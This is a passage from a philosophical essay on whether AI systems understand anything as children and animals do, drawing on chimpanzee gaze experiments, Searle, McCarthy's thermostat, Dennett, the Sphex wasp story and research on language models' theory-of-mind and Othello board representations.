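With these numbers, success when both people face the chimpanzee does not help us decide between the explanations. Begging from the person with closed eyes is nine times as probable if the chimpanzee follows the rules as it is if the chimpanzee understands seeing. Someone who had put the odds that it understood seeing at three to one, a probability of 75%, should lower them to one to three, or 25%, after one such choice. The real chimpanzees chose the person with closed eyes on every trial. But multiplying by nine again for each trial would be a mistake, because any flaw in the test would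 affect all the trials.

The comparison also covers only the two hypotheses in the table. Perhaps chimpanzees understand seeing but don't apply that understanding when they beg from humans, in which case choosing the person with closed eyes would be less improbable. Allen cites experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues in which low-ranking chimpanzees competing for food preferred a piece that a dominant rival could not see. Povinelli and Vonk argue that results like this could still come from rules about behaviour, since a chimpanzee might have learned to leave food alone if a dominant animal has been facing it.

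They propose a test that a chimpanzee could not pass by following such rules. She first tries on two buckets, a red one that leaves her in total darkness and a blue one that she can see through. Then, for the first time, she meets people wearing the buckets. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she must be using her own experience, because she has never seen how people behave in either bucket. The 2019 experiment with the barriers that apes had examined close up used much the same idea, and the apes did well.

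The best explanation is not always obvious. Povinelli and Vonk think their explanation is simpler, because everyone agrees that chimpanzees keep track of behaviour, and only their opponents add that chimpanzees also think about minds. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call reply that a single ability to understand what others see would explain many experiments, while their critics need a new rule for each. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, notes that both sides appeal to simplicity. He also distinguishes declining to say that chimpanzees have a further ability from denying that they have it. If rules about behaviour fit all the evidence, we have reason to say nothing about the further ability, but the evidence doesn't show that chimpanzees lack it.

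It is also not enough for a hypothesis to make the evidence probable. Pargetter considers the rival hypothesis that God works other people like puppets. If God wanted them to behave just as they do, this hypothesis predicts their behaviour perfectly, but we reject it because it was so implausible to begin with. So before we see how a creature behaves in a test, we also need some idea of how likely it is to understand.

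### Common ancestry

Sober's article from 2000 argues that the usual complaint about generalising from one case misses the point, because what matters is how the cases are related, not how many have been observed. If two urns were filled from the same barrel of coloured balls, a single green ball from one is some evidence about the other, whereas if nothing connects their contents, even a thousand green balls are no evidence. For minds, the question is whether something connects what goes on in me with what goes on in you.

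Common ancestry is one such connection. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. If both species inherited the behaviour and the empathy from a common ancestor, empathy had to evolve only once, whereas if chimpanzees comfort their young for some other reason, two different causes of the same behaviour had to evolve. The primatologist Frans de Waal therefore argued that it is simpler to credit chimpanzees with empathy.

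Sober shows that this argument has some force if an animal is more likely to have a trait when its ancestor had it, and if species evolve independently once they have separated. The fact that humans feel empathy then makes it more probable that chimpanzees do too, and the effect is usually greater for closer relatives. But the probability still need not be high, a point Sober repeats in his 2026 article.

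The argument works only if both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. Some ants capture other ants and put them to work, which biologists have called slave-making. This behaviour evolved separately from human slavery, so common ancestry gives us no reason to think that it has the same psychological causes. The argument also weakens if we discover that the two species use different parts of the nervous system to produce the behaviour.

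Machines lack this support because they share no ancestors with us. Sober thinks that we arguably have no reason to infer from our own case what causes a computer's behaviour, and he says much the same about creatures that evolved on another planet. We might still credit such creatures with minds, but we would have to do so based on their behaviour, without assuming that the same behaviour has the same cause in them as in us.

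Suppose, for illustration, that an ape and a machine both do something that is nine times as probable with understanding as without it. If common ancestry already gives us reason to put the odds that the ape understands at even, the behaviour raises them to nine to one, a probability of 90%. If we start at one to nine for the machine, the odds rise only to even, or 50%. The behaviour counts equally in both cases, so we can be more confident about the ape without applying a double standard. But a lack of shared ancestry is not itself evidence that the machine doesn't understand, so anyone who starts at one to nine needs another reason for such a low figure.

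Resemblance can also come from connections other than ancestry. Sober points out that students of the same teacher may resemble each other without being related. Language models learn from human writing, which may connect them with us in a similar way, though they might pick up the words without the understanding.

### Searle's two reasons and the other minds reply

Searle gives two reasons why we naturally credit apes, monkeys and dogs with intentionality. First, we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, which is an inference to the best explanation. Second, their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours: "that is an eye, that a nose, this is its skin". This second reason is close to Mill's point that other people had bodies like his.

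Searle admits that we would also credit a robot with mental states if it behaved enough like us and we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would change our minds if we discovered that it was running a formal program, because we could then explain its behaviour without mentioning a mind.

That last step is doubtful as it stands, because we can also describe how a dog's nerve cells work without mentioning a mind. So Searle has to rely on the Chinese room argument to show that a program is different.

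Critics at Yale raised an objection to the Chinese room that is similar to the argument from consistency. They said that we know other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, and that a computer could in principle pass the same tests, so if we credit people with understanding, we must credit the computer with it too. Searle calls this the other minds reply and thinks it deserves only a short answer. He says the question is what he is attributing to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argues that it cannot just be running a program and giving the right answers, because the man in the room does both without understanding Chinese.

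This is a good reply to anyone who thinks understanding is just giving the right answers, but it is weaker against someone who treats right answers as evidence of understanding. Smoke is good evidence of fire even though a theatre can produce smoke with a machine. Likewise, right answers could be evidence of understanding even if the man in the room can give them without it. If the Chinese room argument succeeds, we have a separate reason to discount a computer's answers. Anyone who doubts the argument, perhaps because the whole system might understand, should still give those answers some weight.

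If only Searle's reason about behaviour applies to an AI system, Mill's argument loses its premise about similar bodies, Hyslop's version fails because it depends on similar physical causes, and common ancestry gives no support. We can still compare how probable the system's behaviour would be with and without understanding, since that comparison doesn't require the system to resemble us. But the probability of success without understanding is harder to estimate for a machine than for an animal. Researchers know a good deal about how animals work, so when a dog goes to the right box, they know which other explanations to check. A machine may get the right answer in ways nobody has thought of.

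Octopuses are a difficult case for anyone who thinks that behaviour is no evidence of understanding without common ancestry. Our last common ancestor with them was probably a simple worm-like animal, so we and octopuses can't have inherited our ways of solving problems from it. Someone who credits an octopus with some understanding because it can work out how to open a jar is relying mainly on its behaviour. She can still point out that an octopus has nerve cells and a computer does not, but she would then have to explain why nerve cells matter.

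## Thermostats, wasps and the lower limit of understanding

If behaviour can be evidence of understanding even in creatures very unlike us, it is hard to say where it stops being evidence. A thermostat, for example, responds appropriately to the cold. If it also meets the criteria we use to attribute understanding to a dog, the argument from consistency proves too much, and most people would rather give up those criteria than accept that a thermostat understands anything.

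### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) wrote that even a machine as simple as a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting and on when it is a degree below. He credited it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

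McCarthy admitted that he meant this partly as a provocation, but he set conditions. He considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought the thermostat met the first condition but barely met the second, because we already know how thermostats work. Ascribing beliefs is most useful for things whose workings we know little about.

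McCarthy gave an example from his own house, which had become too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact a controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it had failed, since it neither reported the failure nor adapted to it.

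McCarthy also had standards for deciding which beliefs to ascribe. The beliefs should change sensibly as new information comes in, be reasonably consistent, and lead to actions that serve the machine's goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain what the machine does, so we should ascribe none to stones. He also found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complicated than thermostats.

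He wrote that we need not say the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. He thought that understanding something should involve knowing a body of facts about it, including general laws that can be used to work out answers to questions. So even the best-known defender of the view that thermostats have beliefs does not offer the thermostat as a case of partial understanding.

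### Searle's reply and Boden's minimum

Searle quotes McCarthy's remark and replies that if it were true, "the mind is everywhere". He argues that a science of the mind should distinguish minds from thermostats and livers, and that a theory on which all of them have beliefs cannot do this. He takes it as a starting point that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He admits that he gives no argument for this, but he invites the reader to think hard for a minute about what it would take for the hunk of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious.

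Searle overstates McCarthy's view when he extends it to telephones and light switches, since McCarthy was writing about machines that solve problems. But Searle has the better case on the thermostat itself, and McCarthy's own condition helps to show why. If a woman believes that her room is too cold, we can expect her to put on a sweater, shut the window or complain to the landlord. If she notices that she is sitting next to an open freezer, she may change her mind. Knowing the thermostat's "belief" lets us predict only what will happen to one switch. The word "belief" probably doesn't express the same information in both cases.

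The thermostat also fails the criteria that experimenters use for children and animals. If someone holds a lit match under it in a freezing room, it will turn off the heat. It has no second way to detect whether the room is cold and no other use for the information, and one sentence can fully explain what it does. Someone can therefore apply those criteria to a dog and a chatbot without having to say that a thermostat has any understanding.

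Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued in "Escaping from the Chinese Room" (1988) that even a simple program involves a minimal understanding of its own instructions, which Searle had overlooked. She pointed out that the man in the room must understand the English rules to follow them, and she thought a computer's relation to its program was roughly the same. An instruction to compare two symbols makes the machine compare them, so in her view the instruction is not just a meaningless shape to it.

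A critic can answer that an instruction merely causes the machine to act, as turning a key causes a lock to open, and that nobody says the lock understands the key. If Boden is right, though, a computer's understanding is slightly above Searle's zero. So is a pocket calculator's, but not a simple thermostat's, because a thermostat has no program to understand. This is still little evidence that a chatbot understands what it talks about. Being able to carry out "compare these two symbols" is a long way from understanding why two words rhyme, or what a hamburger is, which was Searle's question.

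### The intentional stance

Dennett turned the practical side of McCarthy's idea into a general account of belief. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes his favourite example, a computer that plays chess. We can try to predict its next move in three ways:

- From the physical stance, we trace what happens in its circuits using the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but it would take far too long.
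- From the design stance, we work out what its program tells it to do, and assume that nothing is broken.
- From the intentional stance, we ask what a good move would be, given the information the computer has, and expect it to make that move.

For Dennett, an intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict from the intentional stance. We credit it with the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive, and the desires it ought to have, given what it needs. Then we expect it to do whatever would be rational. Dennett assumes nothing about what goes on inside the system, so two robots with quite different programs could have all the same beliefs if they acted alike.

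In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. On one, asking whether someone has a particular belief is like asking whether she has a virus, which is a fact about what is inside her. On the other, it is like asking whether she has style or talent, which depends partly on how others interpret her. Dennett keeps something of both, holding that belief is perfectly objective but that we can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance.

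Dennett allowed that we can take this stance towards a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a requirement that would exclude thermostats, called the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases. In all of them, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. Mentioning its beliefs and desires therefore tells us something that a description of its mechanisms would leave out. With a thermostat, one mechanism explains every case, so talk of wanting and thinking adds nothing.

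McCarthy had a partial answer to this. Different thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, and what they share is easier to describe in terms of belief. That is true of thermostats as a group, but the unity condition is about the variety in what a single creature does. A chatbot seems much more like the animal. It can arrive at the same answer from a question in French, a table of figures or a badly spelled complaint, and nobody has a short mechanical explanation that covers just those cases. We can use the condition to decide when it is worth talking about beliefs, but not to judge how much the believer understands.

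Stich thinks much of what Dennett says is nearly true, but he wants to remove Dennett's instrumentalism, which treats beliefs as convenient fictions for predicting behaviour, and what Stich calls an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality".

Instrumentalism would make the argument from consistency easy to defend. People successfully predict what chatbots will write by asking what a sensible reply would be, much as they predict what a dog will do by asking what it wants. But if understanding requires only that such predictions succeed, the conclusion is about which descriptions people find convenient, and few people who deny that chatbots understand anything would dispute that. Searle had a similar worry about McCarthy's view. If the difference between minds and other things depends on the observer, someone could treat hurricanes as having minds and people as lacking them.

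A method that starts by assuming rationality is badly suited to measuring partial understanding, which is visible largely in departures from what a fully rational creature would do. A rational child who could recite the number words would use them to count out four toys for the puppet, but a two-knower just grabs a handful. We can reconcile this with rationality by saying that she thinks "four" means something like "some", but we know that only because psychologists studied her mistakes.

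### Competence without comprehension

Dennett did not think that everything we can treat as rational understands what it is doing. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he writes that nature is full of "competence without comprehension", from bacteria upwards. He argues that comprehension is nearly always optional, and that where it appears it is partial and variable, even in humans.

One of Dennett's examples is the rat, which can learn from a single illness to avoid a food it smelled beforehand. The rat relies so heavily on smell that an experimenter can easily trick it, although it appears to have drawn a sensible conclusion about what made it ill. Dennett describes the mechanism as a less demanding substitute for a model with more comprehension in it. He therefore recommends that researchers assume animals, including chimpanzees, lack human-level comprehension until there is evidence to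 the contrary. This recommendation is close to Morgan's canon, and Dennett cites Morgan for it.

People who dismiss chatbots often use Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", which fairly describes how a system can get things right without knowing why. But he applied it to children too. He argues that children begin using words before they understand them, gradually notice that they are using them, and adjust what they mean by them to fit the people they talk to. In this account, comprehension results from practice with language, so a good deal of a toddler's speech is competence without much comprehension.

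Dennett's starting assumption concerns comprehension at the human level. A dog could lack that and still understand where its food is, and a chatbot could lack it and still understand some things. Someone who quotes "competence without comprehension" against a chatbot has therefore shown at most that it might perform well without comprehension, and still needs evidence that it does.

### The digger wasp

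The usual illustration of clever behaviour without understanding is a digger wasp called *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. An experimenter reportedly moved the cricket forty times, and she never pulled it straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be mechanical, and Dennett retold the story for 30 years.

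Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the wasp anecdote to its source and found that the original results were mixed. Hofstadter and Dennett took it from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who published it in 1963 in a book about the brain. It goes back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did move one wasp's cricket forty times and reported the result in 1879. But Fabre repeated the experiment with a second colony of the same species. After two or three attempts, a wasp there seized the cricket and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours did the same sooner or later. Fabre decided that these wasps were the exceptions.

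Other researchers also got mixed results. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp of a related species on three days. She gave up the extra inspection after they had moved her grasshopper four times on each of the first two days and seven times on the last. Wooldridge's probable source mentions the Peckhams' finding directly after Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out. Two later researchers studied wasps that hunt caterpillars and could make one species repeat itself up to twenty times, while another stopped after three or four.

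In 1985, Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test, on 31 wasps. She moved each wasp's prey to 15 different places around the burrow in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop by pulling the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four failed to finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition had a purpose, because prey pulled in carelessly can easily get stuck. Some wasps also go inside to turn round, so their visit is not just an inspection.

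Twelve wasps out of 31 is a lot, but one rigid routine doesn't show what the whole animal is like. Gerard Baerends, who got the twenty repetitions, also found that a wasp of the same species looks after several nests at once. She visits a nest without bringing a caterpillar, and what she finds there affects how many she brings later that day and even the next day. Baerends confirmed this by changing the number of caterpillars in the nest himself. An animal that remembers the state of several nests until the next day is not much like a machine with a single loop.

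This doesn't prove that the wasp understands what her burrow is for. A habit can weaken when it repeatedly fails to produce its usual result, and that alone could explain why some wasps broke out of the routine. But the story is now a much weaker example of competence with no comprehension at all. The same caution applies to chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6's repeated errors under the spacecraft statute were highly sphexish, yet it decided most of the cases correctly.

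Keijzer suggests two reasons why people keep telling the story. The first is that it suits opposite purposes. Fabre, who rejected evolution, used it to separate insects from people, while Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human intelligence is mechanical too. The second is that it may exploit an intuition. In one experiment, people stopped seeing moving shapes as alive once they could start the movement themselves. Keijzer hypothesizes that a wasp that repeats itself whenever we like similarly starts to seem like a device rather than a creature. A chatbot that repeats a mistake on demand may give the same impression. If the hypothesis is right, the feeling that nobody is there comes partly from our being in control, and is poor evidence about the wasp or the chatbot.

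### Instrumental knowledge

In *Knowledge in Animals and Machines* (January 2026), the philosopher L. A. Paul orders organisms from worms to humans. She puts the wasp below the limit and language models above it, crediting the models with what she calls instrumental knowledge.

Paul introduced the term "instrumental knowledge" in 2024 with the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim. In their view, a language model has instrumental knowledge of a certain kind of task, such as summarising reports, if it can do the task reliably by predicting text. Yildirim and Paul contrasted this with the worldly knowledge that people have. They suggested that a model which produces the right words must have inferred the structure of the task, and that this structure may reflect causes and objects in the real world. The model might then have some worldly knowledge too, though they conceded that this idea takes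 a leap of faith.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that crediting a language model with knowledge takes three mistakes: treating a model of something as the thing itself, treating word prediction as a way to learn about causes, and treating a language model as an agent. They compare language models to maps and abacuses. A map doesn't know the way home, although a person who reads it may. The map isn't ignorant either, because it is only a tool, and knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it.

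They also object to the name "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists already use for what an animal learns when it discovers that its own actions make a difference, as a rat does when pressing a lever brings food. Goddu and colleagues illustrate the contrast with coloured lights on a wall that go green, yellow, red, and then green again. Someone who has watched for a while can predict the next colour, but may not know that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or what would make it stop. They argue that prediction alone, however good, will never give her the notion of making something happen.

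That is a good reason not to infer an understanding of causes from successful prediction, but it is less clear that it rules out such understanding in language models. The woman watching the lights has seen nothing else, whereas a language model learns from text in which people explain how traffic signals work and what happens when they fail. Training that rewards correct answers is also at least a little like giving food to a rat that presses the lever. The comparison with a map does not settle whether any of this gives a model more than skill with words, because a model, unlike a map, can be asked what would happen if the bridge were closed. Settling that question takes experiments on what models can do and what goes on inside them.

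Paul compares the language model to a small child working a television. A two-year-old can press the right button and get her cartoon without knowing anything about signals or screens. We would happily say that she knows how to work the television, even though her knowledge is shallow.

But the child has instrumental knowledge in the older sense as well. She presses the button to make the picture appear. If nothing happens, she presses harder, tries another button, or brings the remote control to her father. Goddu and colleagues could therefore accept everything Paul says about the child and still deny that it applies to a system that only predicts words. The comparison works best for a language model that acts and sees the results. Such a model can run a program it has written, read the error message and correct the program, which resembles trying another button.

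### An old concept or a new one

People often extend a word to new cases without changing what it means. When biologists discovered that some mammals lay eggs, they kept calling them mammals. In other cases an old word acquires a second meaning. We say that a computer has a memory, but nobody concludes from this that it remembers experiences as a person does. The question about instrumental knowledge is whether it is knowledge in the ordinary sense or in a second sense of the word.

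McCarthy's condition for legitimate talk gives us a reasonable test, which is whether the word expresses the same information about the machine as about a person or an animal. If I hear that a child knows how to work the television, I expect her to manage with a slightly different remote control, to notice when it isn't working, and to use it when she wants a cartoon. If "the model has instrumental knowledge of arithmetic" similarly leads me to expect that the model will cope with unfamiliar problems and notice some of its mistakes, then the old concept has been extended. If the phrase means only that the model usually produces the right digits, it adds nothing to what we already knew, and "knowledge" is being used with a different meaning.

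If success at a task were enough for knowledge, the thermostat would have it, and so would the wasp, which nearly always gets her cricket into the burrow. A standard that admits the language model but excludes the wasp must therefore also require something that the model has and the wasp lacks. Breadth is a plausible candidate, since a language model can do thousands of tasks and a wasp only a few. Freedom from pointless repetition is a worse one, because some wasps stop repeating their routine and some models keep repeating theirs.

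The argument from consistency requires "understanding" to mean the same thing for children and machines. A critic can agree that language models have instrumental knowledge, just as she can agree that computers have memory, and still deny that they understand anything in the sense that a dog understands where its food is. To persuade her, a defender of the argument has to show that some machine meets the same criteria for understanding that the dog does.

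## How AI systems perform on tests of understanding

Whether any AI system meets the criteria that psychologists use for children and animals is a factual question whose answer has kept changing since 2022. Researchers have tested AI systems longest with false-belief stories, because a language model can read the same story and answer the same question as a person.

### False-belief stories from 2022 to 2024

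GPT-3 did somewhat worse than people on the stories about the moved book that Trott and colleagues gave to both, but that result depends a good deal on which people are counted. The researchers recruited 1,156 people online and excluded almost half, mostly for giving a wrong answer about where the object was at the start or end of the story. Before those exclusions, 73.1% of the people who named one of the two locations were right, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5%. Trott and colleagues had decided in advance whom to exclude, and careful readers are probably the fairer comparison.

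Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and believe. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) tested 11 models on 40 newly written tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She doesn't look inside, so she should think it contains chocolate. Each task also had three versions in which the character's belief would be true, for instance because Sam opens the bag first. Each of these four versions also had a reversed form, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label. A model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to get credit for a task. The oldest and smallest models solved none. Two models from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%. Kosinski compares GPT-4's score with the performance of six-year-olds, but the figures for children come from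 other experiments, which usually have easier scoring.

GPT-3-davinci-003, one of the two models that scored 20%, had solved 90% of the tasks in the first version of the study. Its score fell to 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% after he added true-belief versions. A model that always answers as if the character is wrong will do well on false-belief stories and fail the others, so much of this model's early success probably had little to do with keeping track of beliefs. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%.

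In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about the older model by changing small details of the stories. When he made Sam's bag transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that she believed it was full of chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark takes a cat out of a basket and puts it in a box while John is away. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket.

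Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a good average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. Kosinski replies that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail the story about the transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency, not because it doesn't understand belief. The point about transparency is fair, but it doesn't explain the mistake about Mark, who moved the cat himself.

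Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested people as well as models on altered stories, which had not been done in the earlier exchange. In their main experiment, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 all got standard false-belief stories almost entirely right, as people did. The GPT models again did badly on altered stories like Ullman's, but the 757 people who read them also failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that the changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind, which was evidently wrong for some of the changes.

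Strachan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 made mistakes on one test apparently because it was reluctant to commit itself to inferences it could draw. In one of their stories, Lisa visits Jill and calls her curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story didn't make this clear, which counted as a mistake. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. Llama 2 scored higher than people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it tended to say that people didn't know things, whatever the story. It therefore probably understood these stories less well than GPT-4 did, despite having the best score.

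### Newer tests of belief

By 2025 the standard test stories no longer distinguished the leading models from people. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They urged researchers to rule out simpler explanations one by one and build a case from several kinds of evidence, as scientists who study animal behaviour do.

One such test requires a model to act on what it knows about other people's beliefs. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, wrote a text game in which characters put objects into containers, move them, and enter and leave a room. At the end, one character has to name what is in a certain container, and a right answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the player can tell or ask another character something, which loses half a point, or do nothing, which loses nothing.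 If a teammate has to answer but left the room before someone swapped the ball in the container for a banana, the player should tell him about the swap. If he saw the swap, telling him wastes half a point. If an opponent has to answer, the player should keep quiet or lie.

Ackerman gave the game to 28 language models released since May 2024 and to ten people, who did well on every part. When models had to choose without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Several newer ones matched the people at tracking what teammates and opponents knew, but none did much better than chance at noticing their own ignorance, for example when the player leaves the room while others stay behind with the container. Young children tend to make the opposite mistake of assuming that others know whatever they know. When models could write out their reasoning first, the best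 were nearly perfect on every part.

Another result makes it more likely that the newer models were tracking beliefs. Adding irrelevant events to a scenario had little consistent effect on models that chose an answer immediately, but adding more changes in what someone believed made them less accurate. It is not obvious why a model that had only picked up some feature of the wording would show this pattern of errors.

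*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can coordinate without communicating. Two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and must choose the same one. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a sailor, and the words are "recipe", "anchor", "salt" and "time" (an invented example). If each knows the other's profession, "salt" is the natural choice because it is connected with both. If only the chef knows her partner's profession, she should choose "anchor", since the sailor has no reason to think of anything else, and the sailor should expect this. If neither knows, both should ignore their professions and choose "time".

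Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one leading model in the study, chose as expected nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it performed poorly unless it was instructed to think about what its partner knew. The other models, most of them much smaller, usually scored 20% to 30% when only one player knew the other's profession. They typically erred by choosing the word that suited their own profession, as if the other player must know it too. Gemini also wrote the scenarios, which may explain some of its lead but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

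Results for small models show that it makes little sense to ask how "AI" in general does on these tests. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, returned to the stories about the moved book with 41 models that anyone can download and run. Only 14 reliably responded to what the character knew. The average score was 56.4%, against 50% for guessing, and the best was 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's. Scores rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The leading models, meanwhile, were matching people in Ackerman's game, so someone who tested only the small models could wrongly conclude that machines had made no progress on false belief since 2022.

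### Tasks for animals in a simulated arena

Stories and word games suit systems that learn from text, but a dog that finds hidden food shows a different kind of ability. The closest test of that ability for machines is a simulated arena called Animal-AI. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes the first version, which began with simple tasks that many animals can solve. A program controls a simple creature and has to get food in situations its developers have not seen in advance. A later paper with the same main title, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), reports that researchers can also use several thousand ready-made versions of animal behaviour experiments.

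The first version was the basis for the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2020 competition with tests in ten categories of animal cognition. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best programs did significantly worse than a human child in every category except retrieving food, forming an internal model of the surroundings, and judging quantities.

The programs did poorly on tasks chosen for their simplicity, which supports those who say that machines lack the everyday competence of animals. But the result is old, and the programs had learned to act in the arena and could not converse, so the comparison is not direct evidence about today's language models. It does make it harder to conclude from a chatbot's success with stories about hidden objects that machines understand hidden objects as a dog does. The writer of a story has already stated which objects matter and where they are, while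 a dog has to work that out by looking.

### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

Researchers can also examine what happens inside an AI system, in far more detail than they can with a child or a dog. The best-known case involves Othello, a board game in which a player flips a line of the opponent's discs to her own colour by trapping it between two of hers. One move can flip many discs, so remembering who last played on a square is not enough to tell who holds it.

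*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only on lists of Othello moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to continue games with legal moves. The researchers had removed games with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, from its training data. The model could still continue those games with legal moves, so it was not just repeating games it had memorised.

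Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the model. They trained small additional programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A sceptic could answer that these probes were complicated enough to be reconstructing the board themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues weakened that objection by using linear probes, which are much simpler. A linear probe multiplies each internal number by a fixed weight and checks whether the total is above a threshold:

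w · x + b > 0,

where x is the list of internal numbers, w is the list of weights, and b sets the threshold. Linear probes had failed to find "black" and "white", but they were almost perfect when Nanda and colleagues had them look for "mine" and "yours" instead.

Both teams also altered the model's internal record of the board, and the model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li compares the model to a crow that listens at the window while two friends call out their moves, and begins to call out legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

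The Othello model is therefore good evidence that a system trained only to predict the next item in a list can learn to track the situation the list describes. However, its record of the board is imperfect, and the model seems to rely on it less near the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough to find a legal move. Other researchers have also found rules inside the model that apply only in very specific situations, such as when someone plays on A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

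### Knowing the board and using it

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models trained on Othello would use the board for anything except choosing moves. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each model a little further on a few examples. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards.

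The researchers scored models on two tendencies, treating the same board alike and telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second after learning to predict Othello moves. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training had not helped with the first and had made the second worse. The trained models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes that did not change which moves were legal.

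These findings are compatible with those of Li and Nanda. A model can keep a usable record of the board while choosing moves but fail to draw on it when learning something new. Hurley would probably call this ability an island, since the model can use it for one purpose but not for others. Similarly, many young children can count but don't yet know how adding one more toy changes the number. Judged by transfer to new cases, the Othello models understand the board only partly, and less than their play suggests.

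Vafa and colleagues found an even wider gap in a model of planetary orbits. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. It did this almost perfectly for solar systems it had never seen, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. Then they tested whether it had learned the law that produces the orbits. Newton's law says that the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

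F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

The researchers trained the model further to predict gravitational forces, giving it the true force for 1% of the positions in our solar system. Its predictions were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For comparison, they trained another program on the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

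The comparison puts the orbit model at a slight disadvantage. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a sun, so a list of positions contains very little information about a planet's mass. The other program received the mass directly. But the lack of information about mass can't explain why the formulas changed from one group to the next, or why some ignored distance. The model seems to have learned many local patterns instead of one law.

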